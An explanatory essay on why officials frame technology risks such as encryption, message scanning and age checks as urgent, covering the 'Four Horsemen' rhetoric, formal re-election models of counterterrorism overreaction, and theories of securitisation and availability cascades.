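# Political incentives to frame technology risks as urgent: how officials choose threats and why voters respond

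## What it means to frame a technology risk as urgent

To frame a technology risk as urgent is to argue that a harm is so serious and near that the government should act now and the public should accept burdens it might otherwise refuse. Officials argue this way about encrypted messaging, children's use of social media and, more recently, artificial intelligence. The argument about encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, is the oldest of the three. For more than thirty years, officials who want to limit encryption have named the same few groups as threats.

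In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper Chip, a telephone encryption device whose keys government agencies could obtain with legal authorisation. Officials warned in the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) that encryption could also serve "terrorists, drug dealers, and other criminals". They repeated the phrase the following February in the White House's *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994) to defend limits on exporting encryption products. In the National Crime Agency's *Joint Declaration of the European Police Chiefs* (2024), police leaders objected to how companies were introducing encrypted messaging, citing terrorism, child sexual abuse, human trafficking, drug smuggling, murder and economic crime.

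Critics call these villains the "Four Horsemen of the Infocalypse", after the riders who bring ruin in the Book of Revelation. Accounts usually credit the phrase to Tim May, an engineer who wrote for the cypherpunks, an online circle that wanted to spread strong cryptography beyond government control. In *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*, which he wrote in 1988 and later posted, May (1992) predicted that the state would try to slow the technology by citing national security, drug dealers, tax evaders and "fears of societal disintegration". Accounts often date the phrase to 1988, but the manifesto does not mention horsemen.

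The horsemen label appeared a few years later, and the list varied. Barlow (1993), a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, wrote in a magazine column of the "Four Horsemen of Fear": drug dealers, terrorists, child molesters and unnamed military opponents. The version people usually quote comes from May's *Cyphernomicon* (1994), a long set of questions and answers for the cypherpunks, and lists drug dealers, money launderers, terrorists and pedophiles. That October, in the mailing-list post *Re: Impact of Free Strong Crypto*, May (1994) replaced drug dealers with pornographers. The novelist Bruce Sterling gave a different list in 1994, reproduced in Elon University's *More from Bruce Sterling*: child pornography, dope dealers, the Mafia and terrorists.

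Only terrorism and the sexual abuse of children appear in all four versions. Tax evaders, whom May expected in 1988, dropped out early, perhaps because a fair number of voters have some sympathy for them. Child abusers joined the list, although the White House had not mentioned them in either of its statements.

*The Four Horsemen*, by a cypherpunk (Adam, 1995), gives a satirical four-step recipe for framing a risk as urgent. First, someone picks a thing they want to stop but have no good reason to stop. Second, they choose a fear that produces a gut reaction in many people. Third, they tell the media that the people the public fears are using the thing. Fourth, they announce that the only remedy is to ban it, regulate it heavily or make all communication on it open to wiretaps.

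The recipe is funny, but it assumes what it would need to prove, that the official has no honest reason. Officials would also keep naming the same villains if those villains committed the gravest crimes that encryption helps to hide. In the same paragraph as the prediction, May wrote of the official worries, "Many of these concerns will be valid."

### Three questions that people run together

The horsemen argument combines three claims, about how officials choose a threat, why voters respond to it, and what voters understand of the costs. Each claim needs its own evidence, but people who find one convincing tend to accept the other two as well.

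If an internal memo shows that a minister's staff picked child protection because it polled better than drug enforcement, the memo is good evidence of the staff's motives, but not that the argument persuaded any voters or that child abuse is a small problem. Similarly, a poll might find that most people want companies to search private messages for abuse images. That wouldn't establish whether the respondents were frightened or had thought about it calmly, or whether they knew the search would include their own messages. An official can choose a threat cynically even if voters respond to it sensibly, or sincerely support a measure whose drawbacks almost nobody understands.

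### How an issue gains weight with voters

Political scientists use *salience* to mean how much weight voters give an issue when they judge politicians. Encryption usually has very little salience, but it had a good deal for some weeks in 2016 because the FBI wanted Apple to help it open the iPhone of one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. Salience can change without any change of opinion. Voters may hold the same view of phone security before and after an attack, but only care afterwards whether a candidate shares it.

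A *valence issue* is one on which nearly everyone wants the same outcome. Nearly all voters want less terrorism and less child abuse, so politicians compete over who would be more competent at preventing them. People disagree, however, about whether a messaging company should be able to read its customers' messages. Much of the politics of encryption consists of linking this disputed question to a goal that nearly everyone shares. Once the two are linked, a legislator who opposes message scanning starts the debate at a disadvantage, because they have to explain that their opposition is not indifference to child abuse.

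*Framing* a policy means presenting it through one consideration so that people judge the policy by it. *Reframing the Crypto Wars* (Waldron and Lesmes, 2021), a paper for the R Street Institute think tank, describes a clear case, a 2020 American bill called the EARN IT Act. Its sponsors said the bill concerned child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and had nothing to do with encryption. Opponents saw it as an indirect way to make companies weaken encryption.

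Critics of government access to encrypted data use frames too. Waldron and Lesmes want people to describe the dispute as security against security rather than privacy against security, since weak encryption also helps thieves and foreign spies. That description is probably more accurate. It is also much better for their side, because a voter who would give up some privacy for security may not give up one kind of security for another.

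*Priming*, as researchers on these questions use the term, means giving people information or arguments before a question to see whether their answers change. A pollster might tell half of a sample that scanning software sometimes flags innocent family photographs, tell the other half nothing, and then ask everyone whether phones should carry such software. A pollster who chooses the halves at random has run a survey experiment and can attribute any difference between their answers to the warning. Priming changes what people have in mind when they reach the question but leaves its wording alone, unlike framing, which changes how the policy is described.

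Two broader theories deal with how whole societies come to see a threat as urgent. Securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to survival, so that exceptional measures seem justified. Moral panic means public alarm out of proportion to the measured harm.

### The technologies in dispute

*End-to-end encryption* scrambles a message so that only the sender and the recipient can read it, not the company that carries it. Each user usually has a public key, which anyone can use to lock a message to them, and a private key, which is the only key that can open it. The private key stays on the recipient's device, so the company cannot provide readable text even under a court order.

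When a service adopts end-to-end encryption, the company can no longer hand over the content of a suspect's messages in response to a lawful demand. It also can no longer detect abuse material on its own systems and report it. Such reporting has helped to protect many thousands of children, according to the National Crime Agency document. The European police chiefs complained of both losses, and different proposals address each one.

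A *backdoor* is a built-in way for authorities to read encrypted data. Officials usually call it lawful or exceptional access. The Clipper Chip was an early example. Each device would have two keys, the government would arrange for two separate bodies to store them, and agents with authority for a wiretap would collect both. The long-standing objection is that anyone who gets hold of a stored key can use it. Liberty, a British civil liberties group, writes on its campaign page *Tell your MP* that there is "no such thing as a backdoor for good actors only".

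The civil liberties group Liberty is fighting a current example in court. In February 2025 the British government used a 2016 surveillance law to secretly order Apple to change its products. Apple then withdrew British customers' option to protect their stored photos, messages and documents with end-to-end encryption. Very few of the ordinary customers who lost this protection could have been suspected of anything.

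*Client-side scanning* is a response to the second loss. Software on a person's device checks content for illegal material, usually before the device encrypts it. Supporters point out that the encryption stays intact. Opponents reply that this matters little if a program has already inspected the message, and that a government could later expand what the program looks for.

*Age assurance* means any method of checking or estimating a user's age, from identity documents to facial analysis. It belongs with the other two because a service cannot identify children without also checking adults. It is also easy to get around. Senior British police officers said in the National Police Chiefs' Council's 2026 position, *Under 16s access to social media*, that both children and adults routinely evade existing checks.

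### Warranted urgency and selected urgency

Urgency is warranted when the size of the harm and the likely benefit of the measure justify haste. It is selected when officials pick a threat because it will win support for something they already wanted. Urgency can be both warranted and selected, so showing that an argument is convenient for an official does little to show whether the urgency is warranted. It helps to consider how large the harm is, whether the measure would reduce it, whether officials state the drawbacks, and whether they sought the same measure earlier for a different reason.

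In 1993, Barlow thought terrorism and child abuse were clearly small threats. He wrote that terrorism had killed two Americans in 1992 and that the World Trade Center bombing had killed six people in 1993. He could not imagine an organised ring of child molesters, though "one or two might be out there". His judgment about child abuse now looks wrong. The National Crime Agency, which leads Britain's work against serious and organised crime, reported in May 2026 that online platforms had sent it almost 100,000 referrals of possible child sexual abuse in 2025, a fourfold rise in six years. A referral is a report, not a proven offence, and the number rises when platforms search harder. The roughly 1,000 arrests a month across the United Kingdom are stronger evidence of the scale of abuse. The agency's figure of up to 840,000 British adults who pose a sexual risk to children is weaker evidence,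 because it is the upper end of an estimate and counts people thought to pose a risk rather than recorded crimes.

Even if a harm is large, a given remedy may not reduce it. Barlow's argument was stronger on this point. By his count, American courts had admitted evidence from fewer than 800 wiretaps a year on average over the previous decade, and investigators had solved the World Trade Center case through a serial number on the axle of the van that carried the bomb. A competent criminal also wouldn't choose a voluntary encryption chip if the government held the keys.

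*Is Compromise on Encryption Possible?* (Geist, 2026) describes Bill C-22, a surveillance bill that was awaiting consideration in the Canadian Senate at the end of September 2026. Police say the bill's encryption provisions would barely change what they can already obtain. Nearly two dozen technology companies and industry groups say the same provisions would put every user at risk. If both are right, the bill would carry the risks of a backdoor with few of the benefits.

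The Canadian minister responsible, Gary Anandasangaree, called the bill "the right balance" and said that breaking encryption was off limits except for a "minor opening" in extenuating circumstances. Voters cannot learn from that phrase who would be harmed if a criminal also found the opening. To explain the potential harms, an official would have to say whose data would become easier to steal and what would happen after a mistake. Voters can learn even less from the British order to Apple, because its details are still secret.

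A proposal's history is the most tempting evidence of framing and the easiest to overuse. Waldron and Lesmes observe that fear for public safety has dominated the American debate since the Clipper Chip, while the particular threat "sometimes changes". The threats cited were drug dealers and terrorists in 1993, a terrorist attack in 2016, and child abuse in 2020. Officials in Brazil and India have argued for access to WhatsApp messages to fight disinformation. But a power to read messages would be useful against many crimes, so its supporters will have many reasons for it, and several may be true. A proposal should raise suspicion when its supporters give a new reason for it without changing its design.

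Police Professional's *Police chiefs demand curbs on children's social media access* (2026) reports that in May 2026 British police agencies asked ministers to act against unrestricted messages from unknown adults, algorithms that bring children to the attention of abusers, and weak age checks. They did not ask for a blanket ban on named apps. The police also complained about encryption in that statement, but most of the measures they requested would be nearly useless against terrorists or money launderers, which is some reason to think that harm to children shaped the request.

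### What can be said for the officials

Officials may see harms that the public does not. Child sexual abuse happens in private, victims often stay silent for years, and viewing recordings of it is a crime, so almost everyone outside the police and a few specialist organisations has only a vague idea of its scale. British police leaders say they had warned about the design of online platforms for years before their joint call in 2026. In their view, a frightening public argument corrects for long neglect, and a busy legislature may act only on a vivid threat. Even Barlow admitted he could imagine "bogeymen whose traffic I'd want visible to authority".

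In a passage quoted in ITPro's *Euro police chiefs rekindle end-to-end encryption battle amid continued rollouts*, the police chiefs also reject their critics' claim that there is a "binary choice" between privacy and public safety, and say that technical solutions exist. ITPro remarked that it was not entirely clear what the chiefs wanted companies to do instead. The Internet Society's *Solving Crime Without Breaking Encryption* (2026) counters that investigators now have more data than before, including location histories and transaction logs, even where they cannot read the messages.

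There is also a democratic argument for acting on public fear. When many voters are afraid of something, an elected official who does nothing because the statistics look mild is overruling them. Voters are also entitled to care about more than the number of deaths. Barlow compared terrorism with the health risks of legal drugs, but the comparison works only if all deaths count equally, whatever their cause. Most people think a deliberate attack, or the abuse of a child, is worse than an accident or illness that does equal physical damage, and it is not irrational to ask a government to act on that view.

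I think both arguments are good ones, and both depend on conditions that often fail.

The appeal to expert knowledge is sound only if someone outside the agencies can check the figures, because the people who compile them are also asking for the powers. Voters must also know what they are agreeing to for the appeal to democracy to be sound. For example, someone who tells a pollster that companies should scan messages for abuse images may not realise that the software would run on their own phone.

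## Formal models of why re-election rewards action on frightening threats

Elected officials may do more about a frightening threat than voters want simply because they want to keep their jobs. The security technologist Bruce Schneier made this argument in *It's Smart Politics to Exaggerate Terrorist Threats* (2013), using two imaginary politicians. One preaches fear and demands draconian security measures, while the other tells people that terrorism is a negligible risk and that they should get on with their lives. If ten years pass without an attack, the "fear preacher" takes credit for keeping everyone safe, but if an attack comes, the calm politician's career is over.

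So the calm politician gains nothing even by being right. Schneier doesn't say how the one who preaches fear fares after an attack, but presumably they do well enough, since they can say they warned everybody and needed more powers.

Similar reasoning explains why security measures are hard to remove. A politician who relaxes a rule takes the blame for whatever goes wrong afterward, however unlikely it was. The US Transportation Security Administration tried twice to let air passengers carry small blades again, and politicians stopped it both times.

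The argument assumes that voters never blame the fear preacher for money wasted or liberty lost by overreacting, however the decade turns out. It also assumes that voters credit the fear preacher with a quiet decade without asking whether it would have been quiet anyway. Neither assumption is obviously true, and Schneier presents the pattern as a set of tendencies rather than iron-clad rules.

Several political scientists and economists have built formal models of the same problem. The modeller specifies who acts, what they want and what they can see, then works out what each would do if they all anticipated one another correctly. This method shows which assumptions a conclusion needs, though it proves nothing about actual politicians. In these models, overreaction requires fewer assumptions than Schneier used.

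### Overreaction without panic

*When salience undermines representation* (Di Lonardo and Dragu, 2025) presents a model in which policy ends up harsher than voters want, even though nobody panics or lies and the politician has no private agenda.

The model has three players: an incumbent, a challenger and a single voter who represents the electorate. There are two terms of office with an election between them. In the first term, the incumbent chooses how aggressive counterterrorism policy will be, measured by a number p that is zero or higher. A higher p lowers π, the probability of a successful attack, but it also reduces liberty. This loss, c(p), rises more steeply as p increases. Avoiding an attack is worth s. The voter and the incumbent put the same value on s and c(p), and differ only in that the incumbent also wants a second term, which is worth r.

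In the model, politicians are either more or less competent at preventing attacks, and nobody, including the incumbent, knows which kind the incumbent is. The voter sees whether an attack happened but not the policy, because governments keep much of their counterterrorism work secret. The voter also compares the two candidates on everything else, and gives terrorism more weight when it is more salient.

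Game theorists solve such a model by starting with the second term. No election follows it, so whoever holds office chooses the policy the voter would choose. Any distortion in the first term must therefore come from the election.

At the election, the voter treats the presence or absence of an attack as evidence of the incumbent's competence. Suppose that a competent leader faces a 10% chance of an attack and a less competent one a 30% chance, and that the voter initially considers the two kinds equally likely. After an attack, the probability that the incumbent is competent falls from 50% to 25%. After a quiet term it rises only to about 56%, because a quiet term was likely under either kind of leader. An attack therefore hurts the incumbent's reputation more than a quiet term helps it. This is the asymmetry Schneier described, but in this example it follows from the probabilities alone.

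This clue matters more when terrorism is more salient. With the same numbers, an attack leads the voter to expect the risk of another attack next term to be five percentage points higher under the incumbent than under an unknown challenger. If the voter values avoiding an attack at 10, the incumbent has a disadvantage of 0.5. To survive, the incumbent needs a lead of 0.5 on all other issues if they have the same weight as terrorism, and a lead of 2 if terrorism has four times their weight.

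Di Lonardo and Dragu define Δ as the incumbent's chance of re-election after a quiet term minus the chance after an attack. They prove that Δ is always positive and grows with salience.

The voter's ideal policy is the one at which a little more security is worth exactly what it costs in liberty:

−E[π′(p)] s = c′(p)

Here π′(p) is the change in attack probability from a slightly more aggressive policy, E means the average over the two kinds of politician, and c′(p) is the extra liberty cost. The incumbent's condition has one additional term:

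−E[π′(p)] (s + Δr) = c′(p)

Preventing an attack benefits the incumbent as much as it benefits the voter, and also raises the incumbent's chance of winning r by Δ. The incumbent therefore does more to prevent attacks than the voter wants. Because Δ grows with salience, the gap between the incumbent's policy and the voter's preferred policy is largest on the issue voters watch most closely.

### A worked example

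Suppose each unit of policy lowers the attack probability by ten percentage points, so E[π′] = −0.1. Let the loss of liberty be c(p) = p²/2, so c′(p) = p, and let s = 10 and r = 20. The voter then wants p = 0.1 × 10 = 1.

If a term without an attack raises the incumbent's chance of re-election by ten percentage points (Δ = 0.1), the incumbent chooses p = 0.1 × (10 + 2) = 1.2. If voters care much more about terrorism and Δ rises to 0.4, the incumbent chooses p = 0.1 × (10 + 8) = 1.8.

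| Re-election bonus Δ | Policy p | Fall in attack probability | Value of that fall | Liberty cost | Net gain to the voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the voter's own choice) | 1.0 | 10 points | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 12 points | 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| 0.4 | 1.8 | 18 points | 1.80 | 1.62 | 0.18 |

A small bonus barely reduces the policy's net benefit, but the larger one eliminates nearly two thirds of it. At Δ = 0.5 the incumbent would choose p = 2, and the voter would be no better off than with no counterterrorism policy. Attacks still become rarer in every case, so the incumbent could truthfully claim that the risk had fallen.

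The example holds Δ fixed for simplicity, but in the full model Δ also depends on the policy the voter expects. If the chances of an attack are 10% and 30% at p = 1, they fall to 2% and 22% at p = 1.8. An attack under the harsher policy would leave the voter only about 8% confident that the incumbent was competent.

Showing restraint and explaining why would not help the incumbent, because the voter can't see the policy. An incumbent who quietly cut it from 1.8 to 1 would face a greater risk of attack, while the voter would still assume 1.8 and blame any attack on incompetence. The voter correctly expects the policy to be too harsh but has no way to reward moderation.

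In the model, voters' close attention to security makes things worse, which is a problem for people who trust elections to limit emergency powers. Di Lonardo describes their view in Bocconi University's *antiterrorism and electoral campaigns*. They don't worry about concentrated power after an attack because voters are then paying close attention to both liberty and security.

Di Lonardo and Dragu offer Barack Obama as an illustration. He expressed concern about civil liberties before the 2008 election and then, as president, renewed surveillance measures he had earlier criticised. The case fits the model, but it fits other explanations about as well. Obama could also have changed his mind because he began receiving secret intelligence as president and learned that the threat was worse than he had thought.

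The result also depends on whether aggressive policy hurts the official more than it hurts voters. If it doesn't, more salience always widens the gap between policy and what voters want. If it does, perhaps because the official's own party strongly opposes it, the official may start out doing less than voters want. More salience could then narrow the gap.

### Measures that voters can see

Di Lonardo and Dragu treat counterterrorism as a single level of effort that voters cannot see. *Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror* (Bueno de Mesquita 2007) instead separates measures that voters can see from general measures that they cannot. The visible measures guard against a particular tactic, as airport scanners guard against bombs on planes. General measures, such as infiltrating a terrorist group, work against many tactics.

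Terrorists can switch tactics, so airport scanners may lead them to attack a train instead of a plane. In Bueno de Mesquita's model, the government still responds to electoral pressure by spending more on visible measures than is best for society. The problem is worst when terrorists have many tactics to choose from and when the government cares less about security than voters do. Schneier similarly argues that a politician would rather fund a high-tech intelligence centre, which makes the front page, than more Arabic translators, who are paid from a secret budget. Data are needed to test whether voters reward visible spending.

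A more valuable second term reduces the distortion in Bueno de Mesquita's model but increases it in Di Lonardo and Dragu's. Voters in Bueno de Mesquita's model can make re-election more attractive, for instance by demanding less from the government on matters other than security. The models differ because Bueno de Mesquita allows for a government whose priorities differ from the voters', and the hope of re-election gives such a government a reason to serve them. In Di Lonardo and Dragu's model, the government already shares the voters' priorities, and the same incentive makes it go too far. Electoral pressure is therefore less worrying if officials are naturally complacent about a threat than if they already take it seriously.

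*Terrorism prevention with reelection concerns and valence competition* (Garro 2019) models an incumbent who can declare a state of emergency, which voters see, and put effort into prevention, which they don't. Less able incumbents put in less effort than able ones and sometimes declare an emergency when there is no terrorist threat.

When voters know more about an incumbent's ability, they choose better politicians, but unwarranted emergencies also become more common, and under some conditions attacks do too.

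Of the incumbents in these models, Garro's are closest to the cynical official of the horsemen argument, because they invoke a threat they know is absent. Some evidence suggests that this is not good politics. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?*, find that governments are less likely to declare emergencies in election years, supposedly because emergencies are unpopular. If that explanation is right, voters sometimes punish overreaction, and Schneier's bet is riskier than it looks.

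### When overreaction costs votes

A politician's reputation could determine whether voters punish too much action or too little. Voters in Di Lonardo's (2019) *The Partisan Politics of Counterterrorism* observe more than those in the later model with Dragu. They see both the policy and whether an attack occurred, but they don't know how serious the threat was or whether the incumbent is unbiased. Voters suspect right-wing politicians of being hawks who would always choose the aggressive policy, and left-wing politicians of being too soft to choose it even when they should.

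An unbiased left-wing incumbent can disprove the suspicion that they are soft by acting aggressively, while an unbiased right-wing incumbent can prove that they are not a hawk only by showing restraint. As a result, left-wing incumbents respond to terrorist threats more aggressively than right-wing ones.

The conditions in Di Lonardo's proofs show how strong this second pressure can be. Suppose an attack does 10 units of harm, the aggressive policy does 1 unit of harm by reducing liberty, and holding office is worth 3 units to the incumbent. When the threat is serious, voters want the aggressive policy if it lowers the probability of an attack by at least 10 percentage points. But if voters thought beforehand that a serious threat was unlikely, they may re-elect a right-wing incumbent only after seeing restraint. Such an incumbent will give up office for the aggressive policy only if it lowers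 the probability by at least 40 points. If the policy would lower it by 30 points, the incumbent chooses restraint, even though voters would have wanted the aggressive policy.

Secrecy helps here because more transparency makes it harder for an honest leader to do something that looks bad. If the public has only a 50% chance of learning of the policy before the election, the incumbent's threshold drops from 40 points to 25.

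Di Lonardo shows that attacks improve the reputation of right-wing incumbents and damage that of left-wing ones. An attack suggests that the threat was real, which makes a hawkish policy look justified and a mild one look negligent. When the threat is high enough, voters re-elect right-wing incumbents whatever happens.

*Electoral and partisan cycles in counterterrorism*, a study of Western European democracies between 1950 and 2004, reports that only right-wing governments increased their counterterrorism activity as elections approached. This goes against the expectation that left-wing leaders would try to prove their toughness just before a vote. It does not strictly refute the idea that they have an electoral incentive to act aggressively, because a left-wing government could do so throughout its term and have nothing to add before an election.

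Voters may even prefer a government that does too little. Siqueira and Sandler (2007), in *Terrorist backlash, terrorism mitigation, and policy delegation*, model two countries facing the same terrorist group. Voters in each would like the other country to attack the group, and they fear reprisals if their own country does. Both electorates therefore have reason to choose leaders who will hold back, and the result is too little action. Whether electoral pressure pushes towards harsher policy thus depends on what voters see and on who would suffer from the response.

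### When pressure makes attacks more likely

In Di Lonardo and Dragu's model, voters who lose liberty get some security in return. *The Rule of Law in the Fight against Terrorism* (Dragu and Polborn, 2014) shows that voters might lose liberty without gaining any security.

Their model adds the communities that terrorists come from. Members of these communities also want to prevent attacks, and they can report suspicious activity and discourage extremism. But they become less willing to help when the government targets them with surveillance, profiling or detention. An earlier version of the work, *Terrorism Prevention and Electoral Accountability* (Dragu and Polborn, 2009), recounts that in March 2003 the FBI had agents count the mosques in their areas to help judge how many terrorism investigations each office should open.

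Suppose additional surveillance directly lowers the probability of an attack by two percentage points, but also drives away tips that would have lowered it by three. The probability then rises by one point. Dragu and Polborn prove that stronger electoral pressure raises the overall risk whenever the lost cooperation outweighs the direct gain. This is more likely if surveillance achieves little directly, if community help is valuable, or if harsh measures alienate people quickly.

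A government that knows all this would still increase surveillance. The community cannot observe secret programmes, so it reacts to the level of surveillance it expects rather than the actual level. A government that secretly reduced surveillance would lose the direct benefit and get no extra tips. It also could not easily build a reputation for restraint, because years may pass before anyone learns what it did, and politicians who might lose the next election are rarely willing to wait that long.

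A known legal limit solves the problem because it changes what the community expects. Even the government is better off under some range of limits below the level it would otherwise choose. If the limit also adjusts optimally as public demand for security grows, electoral pressure no longer raises the risk of attack.

The limit is hard to set well shortly after an attack, because the legislators who write it face the same frightened voters as the government does. Dragu and Polborn's argument is more convincing for limits that courts enforce or that a country adopted in calmer times.

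| Model | What voters see | What voters do not see | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Di Lonardo and Dragu | Whether an attack happened | The policy; the incumbent's competence | Policy is harsher than voters want |
| Bueno de Mesquita | Visible measures against particular tactics | General measures | Too much spending on visible measures |
| Di Lonardo | The policy and whether an attack happened | How serious the threat was; whether the leader is biased | The left may do too much, the right too little |
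| Garro | Emergencies and attacks | Effort at prevention | Emergencies without a threat; too little effort |
| Dragu and Polborn | Whether an attack happened | The level of surveillance and other harsh measures | Harsh measures may make attacks more likely |

### From counterterrorism to technology

All these models are about terrorism. Applying them to encryption, message scanning or age checks is an inference, and it is stronger for some technologies than for others.

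The inference is strongest where voters cannot see the harm a policy does. Di Lonardo and Dragu argue that their result covers policies that are public in principle but too technical for most voters to follow. A law on message scanning fits this description, because anyone can read it but few people could say how much easier it would make stealing private data. The harm may also come years later, after the politicians responsible have left office. They would then suffer less from it than voters would, which is a condition under which the gap grows with salience.

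Frightening claims are also harder to check on abstract subjects such as encryption. Lupia and Menning (2009), in *When Can Politicians Scare Citizens Into Supporting Bad Policies?*, model a politician who can announce a threat that may not exist. According to a summary of their work, *Politicians can use fear to manipulate the public* (2009), politicians are more likely to use fear on topics that are abstract and hard for citizens or the media to observe.

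The British government's secret order to Apple is probably the closest match to Di Lonardo and Dragu's model, because voters could not see the order but would certainly notice a terrorist attack. The model fits much less well when a parliament debates a bill in public for several years and technology companies lobby against it. In Schneier's account, by contrast, companies lobby for more security measures because they sell them.

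Child protection fits the model less well than terrorism does. A terrorist attack is a public event with a date, so voters can check whether one happened during an incumbent's term. Child abuse has no such date, and reports of it rise when detection improves, so voters can hardly judge competence from them and Δ may be small. An official who wants credit for protecting children would do better to pass a law that people notice. This behavior is closer to the models of Bueno de Mesquita and Garro, and it suggests a different failure, with too many announcements and too little patient police work.

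Some technology policies also burden voters in ways they notice immediately. Age assurance, for example, can require adults to show an identity document to open a social media account. Schneier's assumption that overreacting carries no penalty is weakest for such policies.

Many of the people who argue for access to encrypted messages, such as the European police chiefs who signed the 2024 declaration, do not stand for election. The police chiefs may well fear blame after an attack, but a model of re-election does not describe their incentives.

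The models also leave out what makes a threat salient. Di Lonardo and Dragu take the weight voters give terrorism as given and don't show that an incumbent would gain by increasing it. In the example with attack chances of 10% and 30%, confidence in the incumbent starts at 50%. An attack happens one time in five and lowers it to 25%, while a term without an attack raises it to about 56%, so the average stays at 50%. Greater salience would give these changes more weight in the election without improving the incumbent's average reputation. A politician whom voters already trust on security would have a clearer reason to talk about terrorism, but the model doesn't cover how politicians choose between terrorism, drug dealing and child abuse.

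## Social and psychological theories of how a threat becomes urgent

Politicians have good reason to talk about the threats that voters already trust their party to handle. The political scientist John Petrocik set out this idea, called *issue ownership*, in a 1996 article on American presidential elections. A party that works on a problem for decades, usually because its core supporters care about it, gains a reputation for handling that problem well. Candidates can do little to change that reputation in one campaign, so they try to change which problems voters think about. In Petrocik's account, Republicans owned crime and defence and Democrats owned social welfare, so a Republican gained when crime was in the news.

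The theory would be wrong if voters who became more worried about crime didn't move towards the party that owned the issue. It also implies that the two parties will name different threats, but on technology they have often named the same ones. A Democratic administration proposed the Clipper Chip, and a Republican and a Democrat introduced the EARN IT Act. Another bipartisan pair introduced an internet decency law in 1995. Child protection may appeal to officials partly because neither party owns it.

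### Ready-made solutions and the agencies that keep them

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) suggests that officials often have a remedy before they have a threat. Kingdon interviewed people who worked on health and transport in and around the American federal government. He found that problems, proposals and the political mood develop largely separately. Specialists refine a favourite proposal for years while nobody in power is interested. Then a disaster or a change of government opens a *policy window*, a short period in which politicians want something to enact. Whoever has a proposal ready attaches it to the new problem, and anyone who only starts drafting then is usually too late.

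On Kingdon's view, an official who wants access to encrypted messages may wait to see whether terrorism or child abuse reaches the front page rather than choose between them, much as an American intelligence lawyer suggested in a 2015 email. One could test the theory by comparing the bills that follow an attack with the proposals that were circulating before it. If most of the bills were new and addressed the specific failure that allowed the attack, the theory would be wrong.

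Kingdon found this pattern of old proposals with new justifications in health and transport, where few people suspect a hidden agenda. This is another reason not to treat the pattern as proof of bad faith.

Many of the people who keep proposals ready work for agencies. A chapter on American defence politics from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, explains why they might exaggerate dangers. An agency's budget depends on outsiders believing in the danger it was set up to fight, and its staff win promotion by being good at the existing work. Few people challenge the agency's warnings, because its staff control much of the information about the danger, some of it secret, and each taxpayer loses too little to make checking worthwhile. The warnings may intensify as the danger fades, because that is when the agency's budget is most at risk.

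The chapter defines *threat inflation* as speech that gives an exaggerated sense of danger, even if the speaker doesn't lie. For example, someone could truthfully tell beginners on a gentle New Hampshire ski slope about avalanche deaths in the Canadian Rockies without mentioning how unlikely an avalanche is on their own slope.

This account predicts that agencies will keep quiet about dangers that would force them to work differently. The US Coast Guard, for example, might hesitate to play up terrorism if counterterrorism took it away from its traditional patrols. The account would be wrong if agencies promoted such dangers as eagerly as those that fit their existing work.

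It also predicts less exaggeration, or at least less successful exaggeration, when a policy heavily burdens a group able to fight back. An encryption backdoor would burden Apple and the messaging companies, whereas an inflated military threat places no similar burden on a comparable group. The debate about encryption should therefore be more balanced than the debate about defence. Consistent with that prediction, American officials have wanted access since 1993 but have not obtained a general law for it.

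### Turning a problem into a matter of survival

Officials who have picked a threat must still persuade people that it justifies unusual powers. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described how they do this in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the main statement of securitisation theory. A speaker with some authority claims that something people value will not survive unless the government steps outside its normal rules. The attempt succeeds if the relevant audience accepts the claim. The government can then take measures that would ordinarily face long debate or legal limits. The theory applies whether or not the danger is real.

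*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) covered military, political, economic, societal and environmental security. *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (Hansen and Nissenbaum, 2009) argued that cyber security should be a separate category. People who speak about cyber security say that networks and individuals need protection, but these claims carry political weight mainly when speakers connect them to the state, society, the nation or the economy.

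That helps explain how officials use child abuse to justify exceptional powers, which the original theory explains poorly. Abuse is terrible for the child but does not threaten a country's survival, so officials who want those powers have to present it as a danger to society as a whole. Opponents of backdoors also link harm to individuals with harm to society when they warn that a stolen key would expose banks and government departments as well as individual customers.

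The theory is weakest in its account of the audience. If governments regularly took exceptional measures that no audience had accepted, persuasion would not be the step that matters. Britain's secret order to Apple looks like such a case, since the public could not accept an order it did not know about. A defender of the theory could reply that the real audience was Parliament, which had passed the underlying law in 2016, or the officials who approved the order. That may be right, but the theory is very hard to prove wrong if the analyst can choose the audience afterwards.

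### Why some threats frighten people more than others

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut psychologists call the *availability heuristic*. After an earthquake, the proportion of people with earthquake insurance rises sharply, then declines steadily as memories fade. The heuristic predicts that a rare harm with dramatic news coverage will seem more common than a frequent harm that nobody reports. The theory would be wrong if people's estimates matched how often harms actually occur, regardless of coverage.

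It explains fear of terrorism better than fear of child abuse. An attack produces footage that everyone sees, while people know about abuse mostly through a few widely reported cases and what others say.

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how talk alone can build up a fear. Suppose newspapers report a murder planned on an encrypted app. Some readers say such apps are dangerous. Their neighbours, who know nothing about encryption, reasonably treat this as information and repeat it. Others keep their doubts private because they don't want to seem indifferent to murder. Each repetition makes the danger easier to bring to mind, so it seems more plausible to the next person. Kuran and Sunstein call this process an *availability cascade* and people who try to start one *availability entrepreneurs*. These may be officials, journalists, companies, charities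 or private citizens, and their motives may be selfish, generous or both.

Nobody in this example has behaved foolishly, which is partly why a cascade is hard to stop. The theory predicts that people with their own sources of information will be harder to sway. It also predicts that people under social pressure will express more doubt in an anonymous survey than in public. Equal doubt in both settings would mean that people were not hiding their views to protect their reputations.

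A belief can spread this way and still be true. Kuran and Sunstein's examples of cascades include the struggle for black civil rights as well as McCarthyism, and they say that such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to problems that people have long ignored. British police could fairly say the same of their own campaign about online child abuse.

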